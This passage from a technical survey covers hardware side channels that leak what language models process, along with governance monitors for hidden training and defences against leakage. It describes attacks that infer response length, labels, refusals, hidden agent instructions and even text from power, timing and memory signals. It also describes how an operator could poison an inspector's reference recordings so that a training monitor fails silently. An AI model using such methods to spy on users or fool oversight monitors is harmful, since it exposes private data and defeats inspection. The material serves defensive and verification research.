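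The observer in this experiment could not read the encrypted network traffic, but could measure the response time and the number of bytes sent in each direction. The researchers used these measurements to calculate output bytes per token, with time as a proxy for the token count, and output bytes per input byte. They recorded both ratios for 1,000 translations into each language, then compared them with 50 requests from one user. With Tower, the observer's guesses among nine languages were right 83% of the time on average. Guesses of Chinese, Russian and Korean were always right, but guesses of Spanish were right only 52% of the time. With one request instead of 50, the average fell to 48%, even when the observer knew the exact token count.

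This would be harder with only a power trace, because both ratios require the number of bytes. A 200-token response could be a short text in Korean or a longer one in French. The length of the original text would help, but prefill times for prompts of a sentence or two are too similar to reveal it. Other attacks on encrypted network traffic, such as *Whisper Leak* (2025), use the sizes and timing of individual packets to infer a prompt's topic.

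Classification is a better target for a power observer because the attack needs only the length of the response and the approximate length of the input. The model assigns one of two labels to a text and then explains its choice, often writing more for one label than for the other. When Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, judged whether two arguments were similar, its explanations were longer for "Not Similar". The observer therefore guessed "Not Similar" when the response was longer than a threshold, which rose with the length of the input.

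Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma2-9B on 12 such tasks. The prompt included worked examples, and the lengths of the explanations in those examples affected the results:

| Observer's measurement | Explanations in the prompt's examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token count | Equally long for both labels | 63–67% |
| Exact token count | Longer for the label that already tended to get longer ones | 79% |
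| Response time | Longer for the label that already tended to get longer ones | 76% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using time instead of the token count lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, however, from 44% to 94%. Counting only the responses where the model chose the correct label raised accuracy by about one point, so there was little sign that the model's correctness affected the result.

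The tests used equal numbers of both labels, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be if the sensitive label were rare. Suppose a medical service gives a sensitive label to 5% of its users, and the observer recognises each label 76% of the time. Only about 14% of the people the observer flagged would have received the sensitive label.

The attack was less reliable against a commercial service. On local GPUs handling one request at a time, the correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.987. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, accessed over the internet, it was 0.37, so a linear fit would explain only about 14% of the variation in response time. Most of the noise came from the server, since the time per token could more than double between moments while network delay varied by only about 30%. The researchers partly corrected for this by sending requests every minute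 to measure the current speed, and they still inferred GPT-4o's label 75% of the time. Someone measuring power would avoid the network delay, but the server's changes in speed would still affect the measurements.

These figures date from December 2024, and the models are now several generations old. A newer model would leak its label in the same way if it wrote longer explanations for one label than for another, but the attack's accuracy would have to be measured again.

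### Counting tokens from another partition

*PAGE404* describes a timing attack on NVIDIA's GH200. After the GPU has read a page of CPU memory 256 times, the driver moves the page into GPU memory. All MIG partitions share the driver, so a move takes longer when a program in another partition keeps the driver busy. The observer triggered roughly 16,000 moves a second and recorded the delays.

The delays showed when the victim's program started and when it shut down. The researchers ran 20 prompts through Gemma 3 1B and fitted a straight line relating the time of the shutdown to the number of tokens processed. On recordings left out of the fit, the line accounted for 92% of the variation in token count (R² = 0.92), with an average error of 4.6 tokens. That is about half the error estimated earlier for a power sensor with 100-millisecond updates, although that estimate was for a different model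 and GPU.

This worked because the program exited after each response. A chat server keeps the model loaded between requests, so there would be no shutdown to detect. Power readings have an advantage because power drops at the end of decode even if the program keeps running.

The token count combined the prompt and the output. A long prompt with a short answer takes much less time than a short prompt with a long answer, even if the totals are equal, so the fitted line would fail on a service where prompt and answer lengths vary widely. The attack also assumes that requests run one at a time.

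The observer has to know which model is running to convert time into tokens. The same delays identified the model from among 20 with about 94% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 72% when the training and test recordings came from different cloud providers. NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider the leak a security issue, partly because the information was coarse.

### Timing a response from another GPU

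An observer may not need to share a GPU with the victim. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the observer's program on one GPU and the victim's model on another in the same server. The victim's software kept part of the model in the server's main memory, as an operator might if the model didn't fit on the GPU. While the model was generating text, its GPU wrote data to main memory. These writes slowed the observer's reads from that memory by a few nanoseconds, and the observer measured how long the slowdown lasted.

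The researchers calibrated the attack on one run of the victim's program and tested it on new runs. When they set the output lengths, the rank correlation between estimated and true length was 0.99. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the responses from shortest to longest, so 0.99 means the order was almost perfect, not that the token counts were within 1%. When responses ended naturally or at a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

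The researchers had also decided before the test that the timing attack would count as a success only if it beat a coarse measure of utilisation at sorting responses into short, medium and long. It failed, because the two methods tied on most of the models and timing did better only on Llama. Nanosecond timing was therefore unnecessary for that task, and a power sensor that roughly shows when the GPU is busy might do just as well.

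The 0.99 also leaves out runs where the observer couldn't tell where one response ended and the next began. With the three larger models, this happened in three of nine runs. Responses less than about a second apart merged into one, and when the victim handled two requests at once, the method detected only two periods of activity across 60 requests. An observer measuring power would have the same trouble on a shared server.

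The attack failed against a more typical production set-up, in which vLLM moved only its KV cache to main memory. Even with 48 requests running, the observer could not tell better than chance whether the model was generating text. This is probably because the software wrote to main memory in short bursts, leaving the memory idle most of the time.

### Refusals, when they are short

Song and colleagues used the same durations to guess whether the model had refused a request. The accuracies below give equal weight to refusals and answers, so guessing would score 50%:

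| Model | Result on new runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.5% in one run |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% and 82%; a third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 50% in one run; two others failed |
| Mistral-7B | No difference in duration |

Qwen2.5 usually refused in a few words and answered at length, which made its refusals easy to recognise. Mistral refused only 2 of the 22 prompts that the researchers expected it to reject and answered the rest in full. Llama's refusals were 90 to 120 seconds shorter than its answers, but the observer couldn't separate the responses reliably enough to use that difference.

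Even the attack with the best result, 95.5%, detects response length rather than refusal, so it would mistake a brief, helpful answer for a refusal and a refusal with a long explanation for an answer.

### An agent's hidden instruction

Duration can reveal more than the number of tokens when the work per token varies. In *PolicySniff*, Fu and colleagues attacked an agent running on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The agent's hidden prompt contained an instruction either to ask for approval before a consequential action or to act first. The two instructions had the same number of tokens, and the server had already cached them, so during the measurement the GPU processed only the task, which was identical in both cases.

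As in the age experiment, the hidden context changed which experts the GPU ran, and running more experts usually took longer. In a first experiment with 24 tasks, the model finished 83 milliseconds sooner on average when instructed to ask for approval.

The observer repeatedly ran a tiny program on the same GPU as the agent. The GPU switched between the observer's program and the agent's, so the observer's took longer to finish whenever the agent was active. In the main experiment, the observer identified which of two instructions the agent had been given 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 89% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both instructions, so the observer learned something that the agent's behaviour didn't reveal.

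The observer knew both possible instructions and had already timed each one with the exact task on the same GPU. Each guess used the average of two requests, and the server handled one request at a time. The observer's program slowed the agent from about 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. An observer in a separate partition detected nothing.

Reading the power sensor wouldn't slow the agent down in this way, but the signal would be smaller. The 83-millisecond difference was measured while the observer's program was competing for the GPU, which probably lengthened it. Without that competition, the difference might be smaller than the typical error of about 40 milliseconds from a sensor that updates every 100 milliseconds. A power observer would then need to average many repeats of the same task, and nobody has tested whether this works.

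### Which data the GPU uses, and how much

Fu and colleagues ran the circuit-board power test with routing from gpt-oss-120b and found that spreading the same activity evenly over time hid the instruction. They also converted the routing into memory traffic on a chip and timed how much it slowed other transfers. Spreading that traffic evenly reduced accuracy from 81% to 48%.

In another test, they sent a summary of the routing between two GPUs as a stream of bits. When they shuffled the bits so that the totals stayed the same but the bits no longer lined up with particular layers and groups of experts, accuracy fell from 81% to 50%. A total can't distinguish many different texts. The attack on the running agent needed only a total duration because it compared just two instructions on a task it had already timed.

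DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the main model in *MoEcho*, has 64 experts in a layer and sends each token through six of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, and for a single token each choice involves the same amount of work. An observer who knows which six experts ran can rule out most possible tokens, but knowing only how many ran reveals nothing about the token, because the number is always six.

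Some pairs of tokens are easier to distinguish than others. The model has 1,664 experts across 26 layers, and the tokens "I" and ";" differed significantly in their use of 333 of them, while the digits "1" and "2" differed in only 87. By comparing enough layers, the researchers could still reconstruct 92.8% of the model's responses. To do this, they had to observe individual experts through signals such as the GPU's performance counters, which an operator can block.

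Power readings lose this detail because they add up the power used by everything the chip is doing. A faster sensor would separate one moment from the next, but not the thousands of operations a data-centre GPU runs at once.

### Reading a response from memory accesses

Sparse attention makes a dense model leak in a similar way. At each decode step, the GPU reads only the KV cache entries that seem most relevant, for example 10% of the cache, instead of rereading all of it. The number of entries read can stay the same between steps while the selection changes with the question and the word the model is writing.

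In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) recovered those selections with a spy program running on the same NVIDIA L20 GPU as the victim. The GPU keeps recently used data, and the addresses of recently used memory pages, in small, fast caches. The spy filled parts of these caches with its own entries, let the victim run, and checked which entries were gone. A missing entry suggested that the victim had used a particular page.

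During prefill, the timing measurements gave a rough count of how often the model used each page of the prompt. During decode, they showed whether the model used each page at each step. Each page held several tokens, so the researchers estimated the pattern within it statistically. They then trained classifiers on recordings whose text they knew.

The classifiers identified attributes of the user's question with an average accuracy of 90.9%. When the attribute was one of 60 illnesses, accuracy ranged from 81% to 99%, depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. The attack also recovered 87.3% of the tokens in the responses. At that rate, a 300-token response would have about 38 wrong tokens, few enough for a reader to follow most of the text.

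These results depended on several favourable conditions:

- Every request began with the same public prompt, and its cached pages stayed in the same place. The spy had worked out beforehand which of its own cache entries corresponded to which pages.
- The classifier chose each token from a limited list taken from the training responses for the same task, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.
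- The researchers turned the medical records into questions using templates, so the test questions probably resembled the training ones.
- Training the token classifier took 2,000 to 3,000 example responses per model, or 13 to 20 hours of GPU time.

Chen and colleagues also showed that the attacker doesn't need a copy of the model. The spy could send its own questions to the victim's service and learn from the answers, with almost no loss of accuracy. The spy slowed the victim by less than 8%, so it would be harder to notice than the program that tripled the agent's running time.

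The most complete recovery of text came from a model running on a CPU. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked serving software that saves work by skipping neurons, the small units in each layer, when their output is zero. The software reads some of a neuron's weights only if that neuron is active. The model ran in a virtual machine that Intel's hardware protected from the server's operator, but the operator, who was the attacker, could still see which pages of memory the virtual machine used.

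The operator monitored just 100 neurons in the first layer, which gave 100 yes-or-no observations for each token. The operator then ran a separate copy of the model, listed the most likely next tokens, and chose the first one that would have produced the observed pattern. By repeating this for each token, the operator reconstructed both prompts and responses with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text similarity on which 1 is a perfect match.

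A power sensor measuring only those 100 neurons could at best count how many were active, a number from 0 to 100. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, even a perfect count would leave more than a thousand candidates on average for each token. A real sensor's reading would also include the activity of every other neuron, in every layer, for all the tokens processed between two readings.

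## Telling one kind of workload from another: monitoring studies

An inspector can check whether a GPU is training a model without recovering any text. Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times, so the inspector can watch for minutes or hours instead of having to catch a single response. Researchers have detected training with current clamps, with ordinary NVML readings and in simulations of a whole data centre's power. One group has tried to flag harmful requests, which is closer to identifying content, but it used a far more detailed signal than power.

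### The rhythm of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts text better. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text, much as it does in prefill. The backward pass then computes how each parameter contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer updates the parameters. Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only forward passes.

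*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes current recordings from an H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which draws less power than the forward and backward passes around it, probably because it is memory-bound.

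The researchers sampled the current about 10 million times a second, but almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differed most below 200 cycles per second. Keeping only one sample in 256 lowered accuracy from 97% to 95%. The inference recordings did not include decode, the stage in which a model writes its response, so the classifier learned to recognise inference without it.

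One reading per second can be enough to tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) polled nine NVML values, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic to and from the GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine GPU models, and 5-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones. Polling didn't noticeably slow the GPU, whereas a monitor they cite, based on a profiling tool, added 1,200–5,300% to running time.

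Power was only one of the nine inputs, so the 98.2% doesn't show what power could do alone. The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows in which no training took place. A GPU doing only permitted work produces 2,880 30-second windows a day, which would mean about 88 false flags at that rate. A practical monitor therefore has to combine several windows before it raises an alarm. Accuracy fell to 43% against the hardest disguise that Rahman and Tajdari tried. The inspector also has to trust readings that pass through the operator's software.

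An inspector could also meter the power supply to a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this using only simulated power traces. When many GPUs train one model, they calculate together and then exchange results, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady cycle because requests keep joining and leaving the batch. The detector followed the training cycle as it sped up or slowed down. With at least two readings a second, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

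### Learning only what the operator declared

An ordinary classifier needs labelled examples of training workloads, ideally including disguised ones, but an inspector can't collect examples of disguises that nobody has thought of yet. One-class detection avoids this problem by learning only from permitted workloads and flagging anything that looks different.

Kimpson tested the idea on 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. He described each five-second window with 25 numbers, such as the share of the signal at different frequencies and how regularly its strength rose and fell. None of these numbers depends on the overall size of the current, so the method uses the signal's pattern rather than the wattage.

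He then fitted an isolation forest of 500 random trees to windows of decode, prefill and idling. Each tree splits the windows repeatedly to separate them from one another, each time using a random value of one of the 25 numbers, also chosen at random. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate than a typical one, which has many close neighbours. The average number of splits across the trees determines each window's score for how unusual it is.

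To decide how unusual was too unusual, Kimpson used separate recordings of decode and idling and set the threshold at the score that 5% of those windows exceeded. On a different day's recordings, only 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows exceeded it. At least 99.9% of training windows did, including those from five kinds of disguised training, although the forest had learned from no training at all. (He measured this last figure on recordings from the days he spent developing the method.)

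For continuous monitoring, he scored overlapping windows one second apart and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. On the test day, this caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted 5.1 to 240 seconds, and the median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds. That median excludes the 47 episodes that began while the alarm was already on.

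The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the remaining 28 minutes, which were all decode, though a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prefill. Kimpson also used only one model, with 168 million parameters, which is far smaller than the models an AI agreement would cover.

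An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Programs unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time and scored about the same as training, so the inspector would have to find out what had run.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, applies one-class detection the other way round. Its verifier learned only from the power traces of Llama models in training. Training runs of Qwen, another language model family, were close to that reference. Inference and training runs of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were further from it.

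Training BERT-base, an older language model, fell near the boundary. BERT is a transformer, like Llama and Qwen, but it learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The power pattern therefore seems to vary gradually with the network's design and training method, and whether BERT counts as a match depends on the threshold the inspector chooses.

A reference made from training is suited to confirming that a declared training run took place. It is less suited to finding hidden training, because the operator only has to make the signal look unlike training to avoid detection. Under Kimpson's scheme, the operator has to make the signal look like the declared work, which is harder.

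### How a bad reference can hide training

One-class detection depends on its reference recordings, which the inspector has to make on the operator's own GPU. Kimpson tested what happens when they leave something out:

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | 188 hidden training episodes | Declared idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All detected | One false alarm |
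| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on when 164 began | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All missed | No alarms |

The fault in the second row is obvious because the alarm is almost always on while the GPU is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure.

In the third row, the monitor fails silently because its threshold is too high. The forest was trained only on decode, so it scores idle windows as highly unusual. The threshold must pass 95% of the windows used to set it, and many of those are now idle. This raises the threshold above the scores of hidden training, and the monitor flags almost nothing.

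An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training a model while the inspector records the reference. Kimpson set his threshold with 340 windows, then added 18 windows of ordinary training. These made up just over 5% of the total, so the threshold rose into the range of the training scores. Detection of the disguised run that most resembled permitted work dropped to zero. The higher threshold also produced fewer false alarms, so the monitor would have seemed to work better.

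The monitor is similarly weakened when the recordings used to fit the forest include training, because the forest learns to classify training as normal. When training made up 7% of the windows in those recordings, the monitor flagged no part of a separate, undisguised training run.

The inspector can check the monitor by running some known training. This would expose the fault in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training instead of 100%, but not the 18 added windows, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. To expose those as well, the inspector needs to run training that is well disguised as permitted work.

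Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. In a rougher test, he built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. These references flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining decode from the same run.

### Timing a GPU's answers

An inspector without a clamp or trustworthy readings could give the GPU a calculation and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tried four kinds of calculation. Three of them keep different parts of the chip busy: searching for a number with a particular hash, squaring large numbers in a long chain, and multiplying large matrices. A language model running at the same time competed for those parts and delayed the answers.

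In the fourth, which tested memory, the researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then asked at unpredictable times for a calculation that had to read it. If the data was in the server's main memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit beside the data, so part of the data spilled into main memory, which the delay revealed.

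The three puzzles used extra power and slowed legitimate work when they ran continuously. The memory test used little extra power and barely slowed legitimate work, but it tied up most of the GPU's memory. Monfared and colleagues didn't set formal thresholds or measure error rates. A delay shows only that something else is using the GPU, which could be training, inference or a program unrelated to AI.

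### RouteScan: scoring requests from expert routing

In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to judge individual requests without reading them. For four mixture-of-experts models, they recorded how many GPU threads (small parallel strands of work) each expert received during prefill. This count rises in proportion to the number of prompt tokens the model sends to the expert, so it records the routing totals almost directly.

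The researchers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had the same phrasing but different key words. They trained a simple linear classifier on several collections of such prompts and tested it on a collection they had left out.

RouteScan reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. RouteScan's AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999 across the models, GPUs and collections. It was at least 0.954 on harmful prompts rewritten with unfamiliar techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

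AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold, but an auditor has to choose one. In the hardest test, where AUROC was 0.919, the classifier labeled 85% of prompts correctly at its fixed threshold. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless prompts, and 1% of real requests were harmful, only about 5% of flagged requests would be harmful.

RouteScan also scores prompts, not responses. Its data comes from prefill, so the score can't show whether the model went on to refuse or comply.

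The same data revealed little of the prompt's wording. When Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct synthetic medical prompts from it, they recovered none of the exact names, dates or clinical values. The data did weakly indicate whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of 0.746 on scenario types left out of training.

None of this applies to a power sensor. RouteScan divides each expert's count by the layer's total, which discards the total and keeps only how the work was distributed among the experts. A board power reading roughly tracks the total work, with little information about which experts did it.

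RouteScan also has far more data per request than a power monitor. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts in each of 26 layers, and RouteScan uses one number per expert plus four summary figures per layer, or 26 × 64 + 26 × 4 = 1,768 numbers per request. NVML might supply one power reading or none during a short prefill. Harmful prompts could still affect power slightly if they tended to use more experts or load them less evenly, but Lv and colleagues didn't test this.

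### What kind of work, and which words

Distinguishing training, inference and idling takes less than two bits of information, because there are only three possibilities. Identifying a 500-token response would take 500 bits, even if the context narrowed every token to two equally likely choices.

The inspector also has much longer to collect power measurements during training. An hour of training gives 720 five-second windows with much the same pattern, whereas the 500-token response on the example H100 lasts only 2.4 seconds, enough for about 24 NVML readings.

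The differences in power are larger too. Prefill and decode differ by 200 watts in that example, while different words of the same length would probably change decode power by less than 1 watt. Any such effect counts as noise for Kimpson's detector, which flagged only 5 of 850 windows across five decode runs, each at the very start of a run.

The inspector's job is harder in one respect, though, because an operator hiding a training run controls all the software and would try to disguise the power draw, which people chatting with a model don't usually do. Kimpson and colleagues concluded from their measurements on A100s that very different amounts of computing can produce the same power trace, so a meter alone puts only a loose limit on how much hidden work a GPU has done.

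## Limiting what the readings disclose: tests of defences

An operator can stop other users from reading the power sensor, blur the readings, or change the GPU's work so that its power draw depends less on private text. Blocking access adds the least overhead, but it doesn't stop someone who uses their own sensor. Researchers have proposed more defences than they have tested, so most of the overheads below are estimates based on the H100 example.

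### Closing the sensor to other users

Linux has already taken this step for CPUs, in response to the PLATYPUS attack on encryption keys. Fu and colleagues describe each power reading in that attack as covering many encryptions, so the sensor's slowness did not protect the keys.

GPU operators decide whether to restrict the readings. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA advised disabling telemetry for MIG and confidential computing, and said it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Fu and colleagues later tested a container with a small partition of an A100 and found that it could still read the whole GPU's power without administrator rights. The machine's driver dated from August 2024, a year before Chaudhuri and colleagues published their attack, so the test doesn't show whether newer drivers allow this. Fu and colleagues recommend that cloud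 operators protect whole-device power readings as if they were customer data.

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that GPU makers restrict power and temperature readings to administrators. Ordinary users would still see utilisation and memory use, and would get a warning if the GPU ran too hot. The researchers didn't test this, and it would leave some of the signal in place, because utilisation also shows when a GPU is busy. In Song and colleagues' attack from a second GPU, a coarse utilisation measure sorted responses by length about as well as nanosecond timing did. Restricting only the power reading would also fail to prevent the attack in *Veiled Pathways*, which Fu and colleagues cite. In that attack, an observer in another partition identified a victim's language model from NVML's readings of traffic between the CPU and GPU.

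Even blocking all of NVML doesn't hide the length of a response. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) timed certain memory reads in one partition of an H100 while GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, ran in another. The reads slowed briefly each time the model's software launched an operation on the GPU. From these timings, they recovered the exact token count 97.4% of the time for outputs of 30 to 100 tokens, generated one request at a time. The attack failed on an A100, where launching an operation doesn't cause the slowdown. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal.

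### What NVIDIA's documentation covers

NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU User Guide* (2025) lists the parts of the memory system that each partition has to itself, including cache, memory controllers and the paths to them, but the list doesn't include the power sensor. NVIDIA's NVML reference includes a function that reports whether a call needs administrator rights, but the surest check is to request a power reading from an ordinary account inside a customer's container.

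Confidential computing is a stricter mode that protects a customer's data even from the server's operator. The modes that NVIDIA supported in August 2025 assign whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, so no other customer is on the GPU to read its sensor. But a customer with a small model then has to rent an entire GPU.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe two further restrictions in confidential-computing mode. The GPU turns off its performance counters, which could act as a side channel, and gives the server's management controller only general information about the card's health. They don't specify whether that information includes power. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its confidential-computing software list dozens of functions that don't work in this mode but don't mention power readings. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing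 Demystified* (2025) reports that detailed specifications are scarce. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, list side-channel leakage during text generation as one of six open problems in using confidential computing for AI agents.

Software restrictions cannot stop a sensor on the supply cable from measuring current, and encrypting data does not hide the current. NVIDIA's confidential mode covers basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the CPU and GPU, but treats sophisticated ones as out of scope. The operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, has the easiest access to the cable.

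### Averaging and added noise

Averaging over a longer period hides the timing of events but preserves total energy. If the example H100 reported only one-minute averages, a 500-token response would raise one reading by about 11 watts and a 1,000-token response by about 21. An observer who knew that the GPU had handled a single request could still tell the two responses apart, but would lose the start time, the prefill peak and any pauses. On a busier server, the observer would see only the combined power draw of everything that ran in that minute.

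Random noise hides small differences in power draw only from an observer who can't repeat the measurement. The error in an average of n independent readings is the noise in one reading divided by √n. With 10 watts of noise, 900 readings give an error of 10 ÷ √900, or 0.33 watts, so a 1-watt shift from a known baseline equals three standard errors. At ten readings a second, that takes 90 seconds. If the observer has to measure the baseline too, they need about 1,800 readings of the baseline and 1,800 of the shifted power draw.

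A single 500-token response on the H100 gives about 24 readings, so their average has an error of 2 watts. The noise would therefore hide a 1-watt effect of wording in one response, but not in an average over 38 repeats. It also wouldn't hide the response's length, because power drops by 260 watts when the response ends. Blurring that drop would take hundreds of watts of noise.

Noise has little effect on legitimate users who only need long-term totals. Averaging an hour of readings would reduce 10 watts of noise to about 0.05 watts. But the operator would also have to blur the cumulative energy counter, or an observer could avoid the noise by subtracting one counter value from another.

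Fu and colleagues tested noise in software, adding it to numbers from a model's recurrent state rather than to power readings. They reduced each of 8,192 numbers to a count from 0 to 8 (how many of its bits were 1) and trained a classifier to infer two things about each person's history: a private condition, and a rule for how the model should respond. Each had four possible values, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The figures are from two runs:

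| Standard deviation of the noise | Condition | Response rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% and 83% | 100% in both |
| 1 | 49–55% | 89–91% |
| 2 | 37–42% | 69–71% |

Noise that hid most of one kind of private information left the other fairly easy to read, so an operator can't choose a noise level by testing it on only one kind. The classifier was also trained only on clean data, and an attacker who trained one on noisy data might do better.

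### Padding responses to fixed lengths

Padding removes the length signal by making the GPU generate extra tokens, which the service discards, until the response reaches a fixed size. The GPU has to generate these tokens because its power draw drops when decode ends. Holding back a finished answer until a set time would hide its length from someone timing the network, but not from someone measuring power.

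In Solovyeva and Castor's accidental test, responses that all ran to the token limit varied in energy by only 0.8%.

The extra energy and time that padding requires depend on the sizes the service chooses. On the example H100, padding a 500-token response to 2,000 tokens would use about 2,900 extra joules and quadruple the decode time. Rounding up to the next power of two would add much less, because the padded response is always less than twice the original length. If responses ranged up to 4,096 tokens and the smallest size was 16, an observer would learn only which of nine sizes the service had used. That is just over three bits of information, compared with up to 12 for the exact length. Adding a random number of tokens would give weaker protection, since an observer who could repeat a request could average out the padding.

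Asking the model for answers of similar length adds less overhead but is less reliable. In the classification attack by Zhang and colleagues, the observer still guessed the label correctly 63–67% of the time when the examples in the prompt had equally long explanations for both labels.

### Doing the same work for every text

In the age experiment, the private history changed how many experts the GPU ran. A service could remove that difference by running all the experts in every layer and discarding the results it didn't need. Each layer of that model has 64 experts, so for a batch made up entirely of anchors, this would mean 20,480 pieces of work instead of 1,920, or 10.7 times as many. In an ordinary batch of 16 unrelated requests, if each chose 6 of the 64 experts at random, the batch would already use about 51, so running all 64 would add only about 26% to the work.

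Gu and colleagues suggest merging a model's many short GPU operations into fewer long ones, which would make their launches harder to count from another partition. They warn that this takes a lot of engineering, especially when the software depends on closed-source libraries. They also suggest triggering the same memory slowdowns at random, as decoys. This would slow the victim's own program unless the victim rented a second partition to run the decoys.

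A fixed schedule isn't enough if the observer can measure the effect of individual values, as Fu and colleagues showed on the circuit board. In the test where everyone had the same coefficients, the attack took about 6,400 recordings and 21 seconds per person, including controls. A quarter of those recordings gave almost the same accuracy for each fact, so a modest limit on repeated measurements wouldn't have helped.

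Cryptographic hardware often masks secret values with random numbers. To multiply a secret S by c, the chip can pick a random R, calculate c × (S − R) and c × R separately, and add the results. Neither multiplication uses S directly, and R changes every time, so averaging many recordings of either one doesn't reveal S. This method doubles the number of multiplications, and the steps of a language model that aren't simple sums and products need more complicated methods. Fu and colleagues raise the problem for chip designers but don't test a fix.

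They also recommend that services protect a stored recurrent state as carefully as the prompt that produced it, and clear or recompute it between sessions. This would remove the repeated access that the age experiment needed. Recomputing the state for a 1,000-token history would require one more prefill, which would use about 24 joules on the example H100.

### Batching, filler and power smoothing

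Batching already hides most individual requests on a busy server, and it saves energy. Gu and colleagues point out that when requests in a batch finish at different times, an observer may still learn the set of output lengths, but not which prompt each belongs to. They also expect MIG to be used mainly for lightly loaded services, where the GPU often handles one request at a time. Batching may therefore give the least protection where customers share a GPU.

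The operator could add filler requests to keep the batch full. By the formula from Wang and colleagues, an H100 draws about 550 watts with 32 active requests, compared with 126 watts when idle. Filling an otherwise idle GPU all day would use about 10 kilowatt-hours more than leaving it idle.

Filler would do less to hide which model is running. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that accuracy at identifying the model's family fell only slightly when three or four programs ran on the GPU at once. They propose instead that services switch randomly between smaller or simplified versions of a model, but they didn't test this. If the service switched at every request, a two-minute recording would average over the versions, and that average could become a recognisable fingerprint.

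Power smoothing, an optional feature mentioned in NVIDIA's data-centre driver release notes, limits how sharply power rises and falls, which makes a data centre easier to supply with electricity. Whether it also protects privacy depends on how it works. If power always takes an extra two seconds to fall after a response, an observer can measure that delay once and subtract it. Holding the example H100 at 400 watts when idle would hide the end of decode, but would waste 260 watts, or about 6 kilowatt-hours a day.

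The location of the smoothing also determines which sensors it affects. If the GPU itself burns the extra power, both its own sensor and a clamp on its cable record the smoothed signal. If a battery or capacitor in the power supply does the smoothing, only sensors between that component and the grid record the smoothed signal.

### Readings that operators and inspectors need

Operators use detailed readings to divide energy costs among customers, keep the GPU stable and find faults. One-minute averages would be enough for most billing, but a half-second stall during decode would lower the average by only about 2 watts.

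An operator could keep the detailed readings and give customers only hourly totals, though customers could not then measure the energy of their own requests. Estimating each partition's power separately would help, but the method Vamja and colleagues used scales the estimates to match the whole GPU's measured power, so one customer's figure could still change with another customer's activity on the same GPU.

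A similar conflict arises with performance counters, which NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off but developers need to make programs faster. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a separate development mode that turns them back on. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, the check that lets a customer confirm how the GPU is configured, so a customer who runs the check will notice. The same arrangement could work for detailed power readings.

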